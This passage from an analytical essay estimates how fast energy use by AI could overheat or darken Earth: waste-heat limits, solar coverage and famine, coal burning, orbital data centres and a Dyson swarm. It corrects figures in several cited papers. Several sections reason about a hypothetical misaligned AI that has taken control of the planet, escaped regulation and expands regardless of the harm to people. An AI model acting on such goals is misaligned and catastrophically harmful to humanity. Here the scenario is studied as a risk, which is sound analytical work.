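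| What the panels do | Extra heat | Warming, simple formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch all incoming sunlight | 102 W/m² | 27 °C | Runaway greenhouse |
| Cover the surface and reflect nothing | 12 W/m² | 3.6 °C | 7–9 °C |
| Cover the surface and reflect 5% | 7.5 W/m² | 2.2 °C | 5–6 °C |
| Cover only open sea and reflect 5% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The upper figures in the last column use the earlier estimate of 1.3 W/m² per degree of warming. The lower figures leave out the effect of melting ice, since the panels would already cover the ice. With real panels, the warming would be close to the 6 °C that might make biodiversity collapse, but well below the 12 °C that would make most inhabited regions lethal in the hot season.

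These estimates assume that clouds respond to the warming much as they do in today's climate, but clouds might reflect more sunlight than this assumes. *Albedos, Equilibrium Temperatures, and Surface Temperatures of Habitable Planets* (Del Genio, Kiang and colleagues, 2018) compares 48 climate simulations. A simulated Earth with 10% more sunlight than today reflected 35% of its sunlight, compared with 31% for one with today's sunlight, although the two planets also differed in the tilt of their axes. According to the paper, stronger sunlight puts more water vapour into the air, which forms thicker clouds.

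Panels that sealed the sea would probably do the opposite, because little water could evaporate. With fewer clouds, the panels would receive more sunlight, but the drier air would trap less heat. If Earth absorbed 300 W/m² and 85% of the surface's infrared emission escaped to space, compared with 61% today, the average temperature would be about 8 °C, which is colder than now. By this rough calculation, a completely covered Earth might not warm at all.

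A heat-limited AI would also have a reason to make its panels reflective. Light that a panel absorbs but cannot turn into electricity uses up part of the planet's capacity to lose heat, without powering any computers. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) describes reflective solar cells with a higher albedo than the land they cover. In its example of a worldwide solar programme, such cells have a net cooling effect by 2100. If panels over the whole Earth reflected half the light reaching them, the planet would absorb roughly 35 W/m² less than it does today. The AI could then release another 18,000 TW from fusion without warming the planet. The panels would act as a partial sunshade that did not have to be launched into space.

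### Hunger before heat

People would starve long before the panels covered the planet, unless the AI covered farmland last. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) estimates that panels for all of humanity's present energy use would take up about 2.4% of the land. At that rate, covering all the land would supply around 40 times as much energy as people use today, or about 800 TW, which is only about 5 watts per square metre. Tightly packed panels with an efficiency of 20% could average about 37 watts per square metre, but would leave no light for crops.

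Crops grow on roughly a tenth of the world's land, and the world's grain stocks would last about four months. If the AI covered the fields, most people would starve within a year or so, whereas the full warming would take decades or longer. Covering the sea as well would destroy the fisheries, since fish ultimately depend on algae that need sunlight.

People would not run out of oxygen. Even if photosynthesis stopped and all the organic matter in the world's plants and soils rotted, the decay would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air.

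The AI could avoid causing a famine by building away from farmland first. Shulman points out that most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica. Solar panels on the oceans alone could power an enormous number of computers, so the AI would need farmland only if it wanted nearly all the available sunlight.

### A million watts for each person

Shulman's interview is about an economy in which AI and robots do almost all the work and people probably remain in charge. He assumes it could use the equivalent of 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, which is roughly 10¹⁶ W (10,000 TW), or a million watts per person.

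A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, each person's share of a million watts could power the equivalent of 50,000 human brains or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour, 50,000 workers who never slept would earn about $44 billion a year. Today's hardware is far less efficient. Shulman thinks that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about as many calculations as a brain, though it has less memory. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so a million watts would power around 1,400.

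The effect on the climate would depend almost entirely on the source of the power. Averaged over Earth's surface, 10¹⁶ W is just under 20 W/m². If it all came from nuclear fuel, the simple formula gives almost 6 °C of warming, about the level at which biodiversity might collapse. With feedbacks, the warming would be about 15 °C, and the planet might be close to a runaway greenhouse. These figures apply only if the 10¹⁶ W includes the power stations' waste heat. If steam plants with an efficiency of one-third delivered 10¹⁶ W of electricity, the total heat released would be 59 W/m², which would probably be enough to start a runaway greenhouse.

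Panels at sea could deliver the same 10¹⁶ W of electricity with hardly any warming. About 185 W/m² of sunlight reaches the surface on average. Shulman mentions efficiencies of 40 or 50%, and at 45% the panels would have to cover 120 million square kilometres, or a third of the oceans. Even Balbi and Lingam's formula, which counts light that clouds reflect, gives only 1.8 °C of warming for this much solar power. The damage to marine life would be a more serious problem.

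An AI limited by heat would therefore have good reason to start with sunlight. Covering the whole planet with panels that are only 20% efficient would generate about 19,000 TW of electricity, two to six times what steam plants could generate before starting a runaway greenhouse effect. But an AI maximising computation could then add reactors until it reached the heat limit, so solar power would only delay the lethal warming.

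### How fast the machines could spread

Humanity now uses 19 TW of power, and reaching 10¹⁶ W would take about nine doublings. Solar panels now generate only about 0.3 TW on average, so reaching 10¹⁶ W with solar alone would take about fifteen doublings.

Shulman thinks that energy production could eventually double every month. He notes that some thin solar panels in very sunny places already take only about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as went into making them. The price of panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, and he thinks another tenfold improvement is fairly plausible. Cutting the energy needed to make panels by a factor of ten would bring that time below a month.

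He makes a similar argument about chips. An H100 costs around $30,000, which a skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. A chip that could do such work would soon pay for its own replacement.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that complicated organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones, so a whole industrial economy might take years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thought that limited food and the time needed for learning explain much of it. Farm chickens with unlimited food grow far larger in six weeks than wild adult chickens. Humans spend years learning, whereas an AI can copy everything it has learned onto a new computer.

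This answers the objection about learning better than the one about machinery. The energy payback time covers only the panels, but mines, chip factories and robots would also have to double, and the slowest to double would limit the rest. Shulman's own figures for the chipmaker TSMC suggest that chip factories could be a bottleneck. In 2022 TSMC's property and equipment were worth about $100 billion and its revenue was about $70 billion, so doubling its factories would have taken well over a year even if it had spent all its revenue on them. Shulman replies that customers would pay far more for chips that could replace skilled workers. Higher prices would pay for more factories, but they would not speed up construction. If the panels doubled every month, the AI would also have to install 60 million square kilometres of them in the last month, an area larger than Asia.

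Bostrom's timescale of "days or weeks" would require machines that multiply as fast as microbes. Shulman notes that cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours. A single square metre of floating panels growing this fast would cover the Earth after 49 doublings, or about 24 days. But a 20%-efficient panel collects only about 1.6 million joules per square metre in 12 hours, while making a square metre of today's panels takes roughly a billion. To double that fast, the AI would need panels that took several hundred times less energy to make, along with robots and factories that could copy themselves just as quickly.

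### Heat as the last limit on Earth

Shulman expects growth on Earth to stop when some natural resource runs out, and he considers ways around most shortages. Better mining can extract metal from poorer ores, solar panels can float on the sea, and nuclear power can replace sunlight. None of this helps with waste heat, and he says too many nuclear plants would eventually boil the oceans. In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris call waste heat the hardest physical limit to engineer around. Sunshades and special radiators could raise the limit, but an economy that kept doubling would soon reach the new one.

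In Shulman's scenario, people could respond before the heat became dangerous. He suggests that states might receive quotas for the heat they release, as they might for carbon emissions, or move computing into space. A misaligned AI in sole control could limit its own heat, but it would choose a limit that suited its machines.

Without an enforceable agreement, several rival AIs might heat Earth past the point at which any of them would have stopped alone. Von Wendt expects rival AIs to compete for computing power until only one is left. During that contest, each AI would keep all the computation it got from an extra watt, while the warming would affect every AI's machines.

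## Projections from the growth of energy use

Ordinary economic growth would also reach the heat limit if it went on long enough, even if no AI took control. In a 1969 passage that Balbi and Lingam quote, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would be "comparable with the energy coming from the sun" in less than two hundred years. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that the same limit might apply to any civilisation that keeps growing on a single planet.

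Budyko's forecast depended on energy use growing by about 5% a year for two centuries. Growth was close to that rate in the 1960s but later slowed. Nachtrieb and Smith put the average from 1964 to 2024 at 2.1% a year. At that rate, the heat from human energy use would take about another 400 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that if energy use grew by 1% a year from 1800, when humanity used about 0.7 TW, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their formula gives 6 °C of warming after about 970 years and a moist greenhouse after nearly 1,200. Energy use has actually grown by about 1.5% a year since 1800, so humanity is ahead of this projection. If energy use grows by 1% a year from today's 19 TW, warming would reach the 6 °C threshold in about 630 years, or 540 with feedbacks.

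They also estimate the longest time any such civilisation could last, by starting it on a planet as cold as liquid water allows. They again get under 1,000 years at 1% growth, but they seem to have made a unit error. Their calculation implies that a planet would become uninhabitable at only 0.6 to 2 W/m² of waste heat, whereas by their own formula 6 °C of warming takes 20 W/m². They probably measured the heat in multiples of the sunlight reaching Earth and didn't convert it to watts. Correcting this gives perhaps 1,200 to 1,400 years.

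By any of these figures, people would have centuries to respond. AI would change that only if it made energy use grow much faster for decades.

### Sixty-seven years to a boiling Earth

Nachtrieb and Smith argue that AI could do this. The electricity demand of data centres has grown by about 15% a year over the past five years, and they work out what happens if energy use as a whole grows that fast. With a starting level D(0) and a constant growth rate r, energy use after t years is

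D(t) = D(0) e^(rt)

The time needed to reach a limit P is then

t = k/r, where k = ln(P/D(0))

Because k is a logarithm, the size of the limit matters much less than the growth rate. Doubling the limit adds only 0.69 to k, which delays reaching it by less than five years at 15% growth. Nachtrieb and Smith get k = 10.0 for their Kelvin Limit, a surface temperature of 100 °C. Energy use would reach that limit after 1,000 years at 1% growth, or 67 years at 15%.

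The 67-year estimate has two errors, which work in opposite directions. The smaller one is in Earth's starting temperature, T₀. The extra heat needed to reach 373 K is the absorbed sunlight multiplied by (373/T₀)⁴ − 1. The paper doesn't give a value for T₀, but k = 10.0 fits 255 K, the temperature Earth's surface would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 255 K requires 430,000 TW, about twice the 220,000 TW required from the real average of 288 K. Using 288 K lowers k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years.

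The larger error is in D(0). Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW, which is humanity's total energy use, but only data centres' energy use has been growing at 15%. Data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 0.055 TW, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). World electricity use that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity and about 0.3% of all energy.

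If the 15% growth starts from there, reaching the Kelvin Limit takes about 101 years, or 106 with the paper's starting temperature. The table applies the same method to the lower thresholds and includes feedbacks in every row except the last.

| Threshold | Power | Time if all energy use grows at 15% | Time if only data centres grow at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C of warming | 4,000 TW | 35 years | 75 years |
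| 12 °C of warming | 8,000 TW | 40 years | 79 years |
| Start of a runaway greenhouse | 10,000–31,000 TW | 41–49 years | 81–88 years |
| Surface at 373 K, simple formula | 220,000 TW | 62 years | 101 years |

Energy use would therefore reach the level for 6 °C of warming about 26 years before the level for a boiling Earth. The gap is 20 years under the simple formula without feedbacks. Both gaps are between the dates when the machines give off enough heat, and the ocean would delay the warming itself. Nachtrieb and Smith explicitly leave climate change out of their model, so they don't discuss what happens before 100 °C.

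*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, calls 67 years an upper bound because people would die well before then. The paper starts from all human energy use, but the post treats it as starting from the energy used by data centres alone. Correcting this error puts even the 6 °C threshold 75 years away, so 67 years is not an upper bound.

At this growth rate, people would have little warning. Waste heat would rise from the level that causes 1 °C of warming to the level that causes 6 °C in about 12 years. Because it would double in less than five years, a government that spent five years negotiating a limit would face more than twice as much waste heat as when it began.

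But it is hard to see how the growth could last that long. After about 39 years of 15% annual growth, data centres would use as much energy as all of humanity does today. Until then, they could grow partly by outbidding other users. From then on, the world's energy supply would have to grow almost as fast as the data centres, at about seven times its average rate since 1964.

The paper's simulation treats AI and other energy use separately, with growth of 15% and 2% respectively, which avoids the error in D(0). But it leaves out heat, so supply keeps up with demand until the oceans run out of deuterium in about 2200. Just before then, AI would be burning 15% of the original deuterium each year, or 7.5 × 10²² W. Earth's surface would have to be at about 7,100 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate that much heat.

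Faster growth is conceivable for a while. Electricity use by data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA. If all data centres grew by 50% a year, they would reach 4,000 TW in 28 years. The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies much slower growth of about 14% a year. Its newer outlook, from November 2026, raises the projection to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Either figure is equivalent to an average of only about 0.11 TW.

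### The 6.5-year countdown

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) projects a much shorter time. It says heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if Earth's energy imbalance, the excess of absorbed over radiated energy, stays constant.

They assume that the planet is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, and that warming it by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, most of which goes into the upper ocean. Another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would therefore bring it to 1.5 °C. The energy imbalance of 1.36 W/m² adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so this would take 6.5 years.

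The arithmetic is right, but nearly all the heat that fills the budget is energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases have kept from escaping as infrared, not waste heat. Zhu and Zhu call it "un-emitted waste heat" and treat the imbalance as the sum of humanity's existing waste heat and AI's, minus whatever AI saves by making the economy more efficient. They acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance, but their equation has no separate term for greenhouse gases.

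Humanity's total energy use is less than 3% of the imbalance. If none of it turned into heat, the countdown would lengthen from 6.5 years to 6.7. Data centres release about 0.0001 W/m², or perhaps 0.0003 W/m² if the waste heat of their power stations is included. Switching off every data centre would extend the countdown by about four and a half hours, not counting the effect of lower carbon dioxide emissions.

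In one of the paper's four scenarios, uncontrolled AI growth uses up the budget in only 4 to 5 years. For waste heat to do that, computers would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over that period, or 11 to 23 times present human energy use. No plausible build-out could come close in that time. In the paper's preferred scenario, AI drives the imbalance below zero, partly by removing waste from the economy, but even removing all of humanity's waste heat would hardly affect the imbalance. Only the other part of the plan, using AI to reduce the greenhouse effect, could push it below zero.

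The budget also overstates how quickly heat raises the temperature. It implies warming of 0.46 °C a decade, but the observed rate is closer to 0.3 °C, partly because the deep ocean absorbs some of the heat. Greenhouse gases may still push Earth past 1.5 °C of warming within several years, because many estimates put present warming above the 1.2 °C that Zhu and Zhu assume.

Earth would not become uninhabitable at 1.5 °C of warming, although Zhu and Zhu write that crossing that level would trigger a "catastrophic, irreversible collapse of the global ecosystem". Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because the damage grows with every fraction of a degree, and some ice sheets and coral reefs may be lost at around that level. The IEA treats it as a level to which the world could return. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the agency's latest outlook, describes a scenario in which warming peaks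 at 1.7 °C, stays above 1.5 °C for decades and then falls back by 2100. Present policies lead to at least 2.4 °C this century, which would do great harm but is far below the 6 °C at which biodiversity might collapse.

### Burning coal for computers

Existing technology could overheat the planet through greenhouse gas emissions. An AI, or people competing to build AI, could burn enormous amounts of coal and gas, and the carbon dioxide would do far more damage than the heat from burning them.

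*Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (Zhang and Caldeira, 2015) compared the heat released by burning fossil fuels with the heat trapped by the resulting carbon dioxide. Within two months of combustion, the carbon dioxide has trapped more heat than the fuel released. It keeps trapping heat for as long as it stays in the air, and the total eventually reaches more than 100,000 times the heat from combustion.

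A power station that runs continuously keeps adding both heat and carbon dioxide. According to Climate Central (2015), the carbon dioxide from a new coal plant starts to heat the planet faster than the plant itself does after 95 days. This takes 124 days for an oil-fired plant and 161 days for one that burns natural gas. After ten years, the accumulated carbon dioxide from a coal plant would trap heat nearly 40 times as fast as the plant releases it, or somewhat less after accounting for the carbon dioxide that oceans and forests absorb.

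*The climate response to five trillion tonnes of carbon* (Tokarska et al., 2016) simulated the burning of roughly all known fossil fuels. In the simulation, the planet warmed by 6.4 to 9.5 °C above preindustrial temperatures and the Arctic by at least 14.7 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *Arctic could warm by 17C if all known fossil fuels are burned*. Since some of that warming has already happened, the planet would be roughly 5 to 8 °C warmer than today. The upper end would pass the 7 °C threshold for the first lethal zones, but not the 12 °C threshold at which most inhabited regions would become lethal.

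Warming the planet by burning fossil carbon would take much less energy than warming it with waste heat. Burning five trillion tonnes of carbon would release about 2 × 10²³ joules if most of it were in coal. To keep the planet 8 °C warmer with waste heat alone, an AI would have to release that much energy about every 14 months.

An AI running coal plants that burned fuel at a rate of 100 TW, about five times humanity's present energy use, could generate around 40 TW of electricity, more than 700 times what data centres use now. The waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.15 °C, even with feedbacks, but the plants would burn five trillion tonnes of carbon in about 65 years. Today's fossil fuel use would have to double fewer than three times to reach 100 TW, whereas total energy use would have to double almost eight times for waste heat to cause 6 °C of warming.

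The coal resources that Nachtrieb and Smith count hold about three times as much carbon as the simulation assumed, though much of it may lie too deep or in seams too thin to be worth mining. Automated mines might make more of it accessible. By a rough calculation, burning all the coal would bring the total warming to about 11 to 15 °C.

A misaligned AI whose growth was limited by cooling would have a reason not to burn fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide reduces the heat that Earth can shed at any given temperature. The carbon dioxide from five trillion tonnes of carbon would trap roughly 10 W/m², using up cooling capacity that could otherwise serve about 5,000 TW of machines. Early in its expansion, though, an AI would be short of power rather than cooling, and it might burn whatever it could get. Solar panels would still compete with coal at that stage, since they need no fuel.

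Today's companies face a mild version of that choice. The IEA reports that slow grid connections are pushing American developers to build gas-fired generators next to their data centres, with perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts in place by 2030. This may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection, because gas turbines are scarce too, and a reliable supply requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

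The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total. At that rate, they would take about 50,000 years to emit the five trillion tonnes of carbon in Tokarska and colleagues' scenario. Evans reports that the world's carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, so the ordinary economy doesn't seem to be heading for that scenario either.

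### What slows growth, and what would slow an AI

Fast growth in computing has slowed before. A commenter under *The Kelvin Limit* gives the example of hard drives. The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk grew by about 39% a year through the 2000s, then by only 7.6% a year from 2009 to 2018. A 67-year projection from the earlier rate would have been badly wrong.

Data centres already face several such obstacles, of which a lack of money seems most likely to stop ordinary growth. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026. Companies can no longer pay for this out of their own funds, so growth depends on what investors expect to earn. Nachtrieb and Smith add that if electricity becomes scarce, higher prices will make AI services less profitable and slow construction. An AI in control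 of the planet wouldn't need investors or profits, so a loss of confidence in the stock market couldn't stop it from building. It would still have to divide materials, energy and machines between computing and further construction.

Greater efficiency limits the growth of energy use less than one might expect. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025, because more people used AI and because newer uses, such as generating video or running AI agents on long tasks, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. People might eventually have all the AI they want to pay for, and better chips would then reduce energy use, but an AI maximising computation would never reach that point.

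Nachtrieb and Smith also mention the supply of text written by people, which AI developers could exhaust by 2032. That could make larger training runs less worthwhile for a company. The shortage would matter little to an AI that already knew enough to take over the world and wanted computation for a purpose other than training.

Local opposition, planning rules and climate policy would matter even less, since the scenario assumes that nobody can regulate the AI. The loss of climate policy would probably matter most in the long run, because a human society that saw dangerous warming coming from its own power stations would have strong reasons to limit them. It might still act too late, since 15% growth allows little warning.

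Grid connections are a partial obstacle to growth in energy use. They are slow today largely because of permits, queues and the work of extending shared networks. An AI could avoid much of this delay by putting its computers beside its power stations. It would still need transformers, cables and generators, and manufacturers are already struggling to meet demand for them. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025.

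Chip supply would probably limit an AI's growth the longest. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. As with TSMC's chip factories, more money would not make memory factories much faster to build, and the suppliers of their specialised machines are also slow to expand. An AI might design simpler chips or build factories much faster than people do. Until then, its waste heat would grow only as fast as its factories could make chips.

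## Computing in space and the loss of sunlight

An AI that had reached Earth's heat limit could build its next computers in space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth intercepts 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so over two billion times as much sunlight misses the planet as reaches it. In the interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Shulman says that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity for losing heat. Machines on a sunlit Earth could release only 10,000 to 31,000 TW before starting a runaway greenhouse, and the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ W is 12 to 38 billion times as much.

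Wiblin and Harris's introduction concludes that waste heat would eventually force industry to move off the planet. There is little need to keep chips on Earth, and computers in orbit could send down the results of their work, such as drug designs. A misaligned AI would have even less reason to stay, because it would have no customers on Earth.

Having somewhere better to compute doesn't give an AI a reason to spare Earth, though. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) responds to people who expect an AI to leave us alone and mine asteroids by pointing out that it can take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's. It can likewise release heat both in space and on Earth. Whether Earth overheats therefore depends partly on how quickly the AI could move into space and partly on how little it would lose by sparing the planet.

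### Cooling in a vacuum

Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by emitting infrared. Zhu and Zhu call a vacuum "a great thermal insulator" and warn that cooling gigawatts of computers in orbit would take radiators spanning several square kilometres. SpaceX writes in *Starmind*, a page about its planned computing satellites, that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space". It expects to use about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centres on the ground, because the satellites need no chillers, fans or cooling towers. These descriptions are compatible because a radiator needs a lot of area but very little power.

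The table gives the area for one gigawatt, assuming a perfectly black surface that faces empty space.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of surface | Surface needed | Panel area if both sides radiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 459 W | 2.2 km² | 1.1 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 851 W | 1.2 km² | 0.6 km² |

Zhu and Zhu's estimate is therefore about right, or a little high. But the solar panels for the same gigawatt would be larger than the radiators. At Earth's distance from the Sun, panels that are 25% efficient would have to cover about 3 km².

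A satellite might not need separate radiators. Gaalema and colleagues propose panels that collect sunlight, compute and radiate heat. A thin panel that absorbed all the sunlight falling on it and radiated equally from both sides would settle at 331 K (58 °C). That is just below the 60 °C at which they estimate the coolant for Nvidia's Rubin chip becomes too hot for full performance. Each square metre would cool itself, so adding panels would not make cooling harder until they began to shade or heat one another.

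SpaceX's first design, AI1, fits these numbers. Its computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Notebookcheck reports that it would have 110 m² of liquid-cooled radiators. If that is the area of one side and both sides radiate, the radiators would have to be at about 40 °C on average and 58 °C at peak. If the 110 m² counts both sides, they would have to reach about 120 °C at peak, which is too hot for today's chips. One gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 of these satellites, with 0.9 km² of radiators in total.

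### Heat that comes back to Earth

Zhu and Zhu call moving data centres off the planet the "obvious, long-term physical solution". But they object that rocket launches also release heat, so each data centre must run long enough to spare Earth more heat than its launch produced.

A satellite far from Earth would pass that test quickly. SpaceX's Starship rocket releases about 5.7 × 10¹³ joules by burning roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane to carry 100 tonnes into orbit. SpaceX puts AI1's power at 70 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, the computers on board would take about three months to use as much energy as the launch released.

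Putting the computers in a low orbit avoids much less heating, because Earth fills so much of the view. A panel facing the Sun from 1,000 km up sends about a fifth of its infrared towards Earth, and it has to radiate all the solar energy it absorbs, including the part it cannot turn into electricity. If the panels were 25% efficient, each joule the computers used would add about 0.7 joules of heat to Earth, from sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet. Supplying the same joule from a steam plant on Earth would add three joules, while solar panels at sea would add almost none. Computers drawing 10,000 TW in low orbit would eventually warm Earth by roughly 10 °C.

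The problem goes away at greater distances, because less than 1% of a satellite's infrared reaches Earth from geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. An AI that wanted to keep Earth cool for its remaining machines there would have a reason to build at least that far out. Today's plans are all too small for this to matter.

### Orbital data centres in late 2026

In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, to let it launch up to a million computing satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives their altitudes as 500 to 2,000 km and quotes SpaceX calling the project the first step towards a civilisation "that can harness the Sun's full power". Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the agency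 approved the request on 25 November. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

If all million satellites matched AI1, their computers would use an average of 0.12 TW. That is about twice what the world's data centres used in 2025, and about 1/80,000 of 10,000 TW. The satellites would weigh about 2.1 million tonnes. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market flotation, the company had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by March 2026.

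SpaceX plans to start producing and deploying thousands of the satellites as soon as late 2027, although its prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. It has warned investors that computing in orbit may never be commercially viable. The plan depends heavily on Starship, which SpaceX designed to be fully reusable. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Starship put satellites into orbit for the first time in September, and that the launch tower caught the returning upper stage in November.

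Other projects are smaller. The Next Web reports that the start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and later ran and trained language models on it in orbit. Google announced in 2025 that by early 2027 it would test its own chips on two prototype satellites built with Planet Labs. Marcia Smith counts nine companies with such plans.

The main obstacle for these companies is launch cost. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates it at about $74,000 per AI chip on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket, more than twice the price of an H100. It would fall to about $1,600 if Starship met SpaceX's long-term target. An AI that didn't need profits would still have to use materials, fuel and factory time for rockets.

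### How long the move would take

At 70 kilowatts per tonne, computers drawing 10,000 TW would weigh about 143 billion tonnes. That is modest by the standards of heavy industry, but the difficulty is lifting it into space. Nuclear power stations alone would weigh about 35 times as much for the same electricity.

SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that Starship could eventually carry millions of tons into orbit each year. Even at ten million tonnes a year, launching 143 billion tonnes would take about 14,000 years. Launch capacity could grow, but the total mass SpaceX has launched so far would have to double 24 times to reach 143 billion tonnes, while humanity's energy use would reach the lethal level of 8,000 TW in fewer than nine doublings.

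Rocket fuel would also do some damage. If the methane came from natural gas, lifting 143 billion tonnes would emit about 1.2 trillion tonnes of carbon, a quarter of the amount in Tokarska and colleagues' simulation. The AI could avoid this by making methane from carbon dioxide in the air.

Building satellites from material already in space would be far easier. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes about 2.8 million joules per kilogram, 1/22 of the energy needed to escape Earth's. A satellite with AI1's power per kilogram would take 11 hours to generate the energy needed to escape the Moon. Because the Moon has no air to slow a launch, an electric launcher on the ground could replace rockets. SpaceX's prospectus describes plans for such a launcher, a "lunar mass driver", and says that a presence on the Moon would let AI computing grow by terawatts a year. Asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome,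 and one about five kilometres across would contain enough material for 10,000 TW of satellites if it held the right elements.

At one additional terawatt a year, the AI would still take 10,000 years to reach 10,000 TW, so to go faster it would need factories that build more factories. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched one for the Moon, in a design later published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The first factory would weigh about 100 tonnes and copy itself in about a year. Nobody has built anything like it. Chips would be especially hard to make on the Moon, but they are light enough that the AI could keep sending them from Earth for a long time.

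Starship is designed to carry 100 tonnes to low orbit, so an AI might need only one cargo flight and about a dozen refuelling flights to send such a factory to the Moon. In that case it wouldn't have to heat Earth to leave. But Earth's industry has a large head start. If industry in both places doubled every year, and each tonne on the Moon supported 70 kilowatts of computing, Earth would reach 8,000 TW in about nine years and the Moon in about thirty. For the Moon to reach that level first, its industry would have to double about three and a half times as fast as Earth's, or the AI would have to limit growth on Earth.

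An AI that expanded everywhere as fast as it could would therefore probably overheat Earth before most of its computers were in space. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly thinks that rapid industrialisation wrecking the climate is a more important and more plausible danger than the enclosure of the Sun, as he wrote in a comment under Soares's post. However, the doubling times are guesses, and the conclusion would change if machines could multiply much faster in space than on Earth.

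### Enclosing the Sun

The move could end with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing much of its light. Nachtrieb and Smith include a "Dyson Limit", the point at which energy use equals the Sun's whole output. By their formula, energy use would reach this limit in about 1,430 years at the average growth rate since 1964, and in 204 years at 15% a year. An AI whose energy use doubled every year would go from 10,000 TW to the limit in 35 years.

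*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors would take about 31 years. It assumes that turning rock into working collectors takes five years, and that each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. There seems to be enough material, since half of Mercury, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, gives about 4 kilograms per square metre. Energy is not a problem either, because pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes only as much as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Most of the doubt is about the machines, as it is on the Moon.

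Soares uses the swarm to argue that people would die even if the AI had no interest in Earth. If it doesn't burn the biosphere for fuel, he writes, the biosphere will "freeze over" once the AI encloses the Sun or rips it apart. Whether it would freeze depends on where the collectors are and what happens to the energy they capture.

A swarm that used captured sunlight for computing would have to radiate the energy away as heat. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it now gets from the Sun, but as infrared.

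This would change Earth's temperature in two ways. First, Earth would absorb about 340 W/m² instead of 238, because clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30% of sunlight but absorb nearly all infrared of these wavelengths. Second, the greenhouse effect would mostly stop warming the surface. It warms the surface today because sunlight passes through the air more easily than infrared does. If the incoming energy were also infrared, the air would absorb much of it high up and radiate a lot of it back to space.

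A planet that absorbs 340 W/m² and has no greenhouse effect settles at 278 K (5 °C). Reflecting a little of the incoming radiation would lower the average by a few degrees. High latitudes would freeze, but the ice would not spread in the usual self-reinforcing way, because ice absorbs most infrared. This estimate is rough, since some infrared would still reach the ground at wavelengths the air doesn't absorb. Such a swarm would probably leave Earth cold and dark but not completely frozen.

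Soares would still be right about the biosphere. Plants need visible light, and infrared carries too little energy per photon to drive photosynthesis, so crops would fail everywhere. If an evenly spread swarm doubled in size every year, Earth's sunlight would fall from 99% of its present strength to zero in less than seven years.

### When Earth would freeze

An unfinished swarm could be worse for Earth than a complete one. A belt of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would hide the Sun from Earth if it were about 860,000 kilometres wide and lay in the plane of Earth's orbit. Earth would then receive only a little infrared from the belt and would freeze, even though the belt intercepted only 0.7% of the Sun's light.

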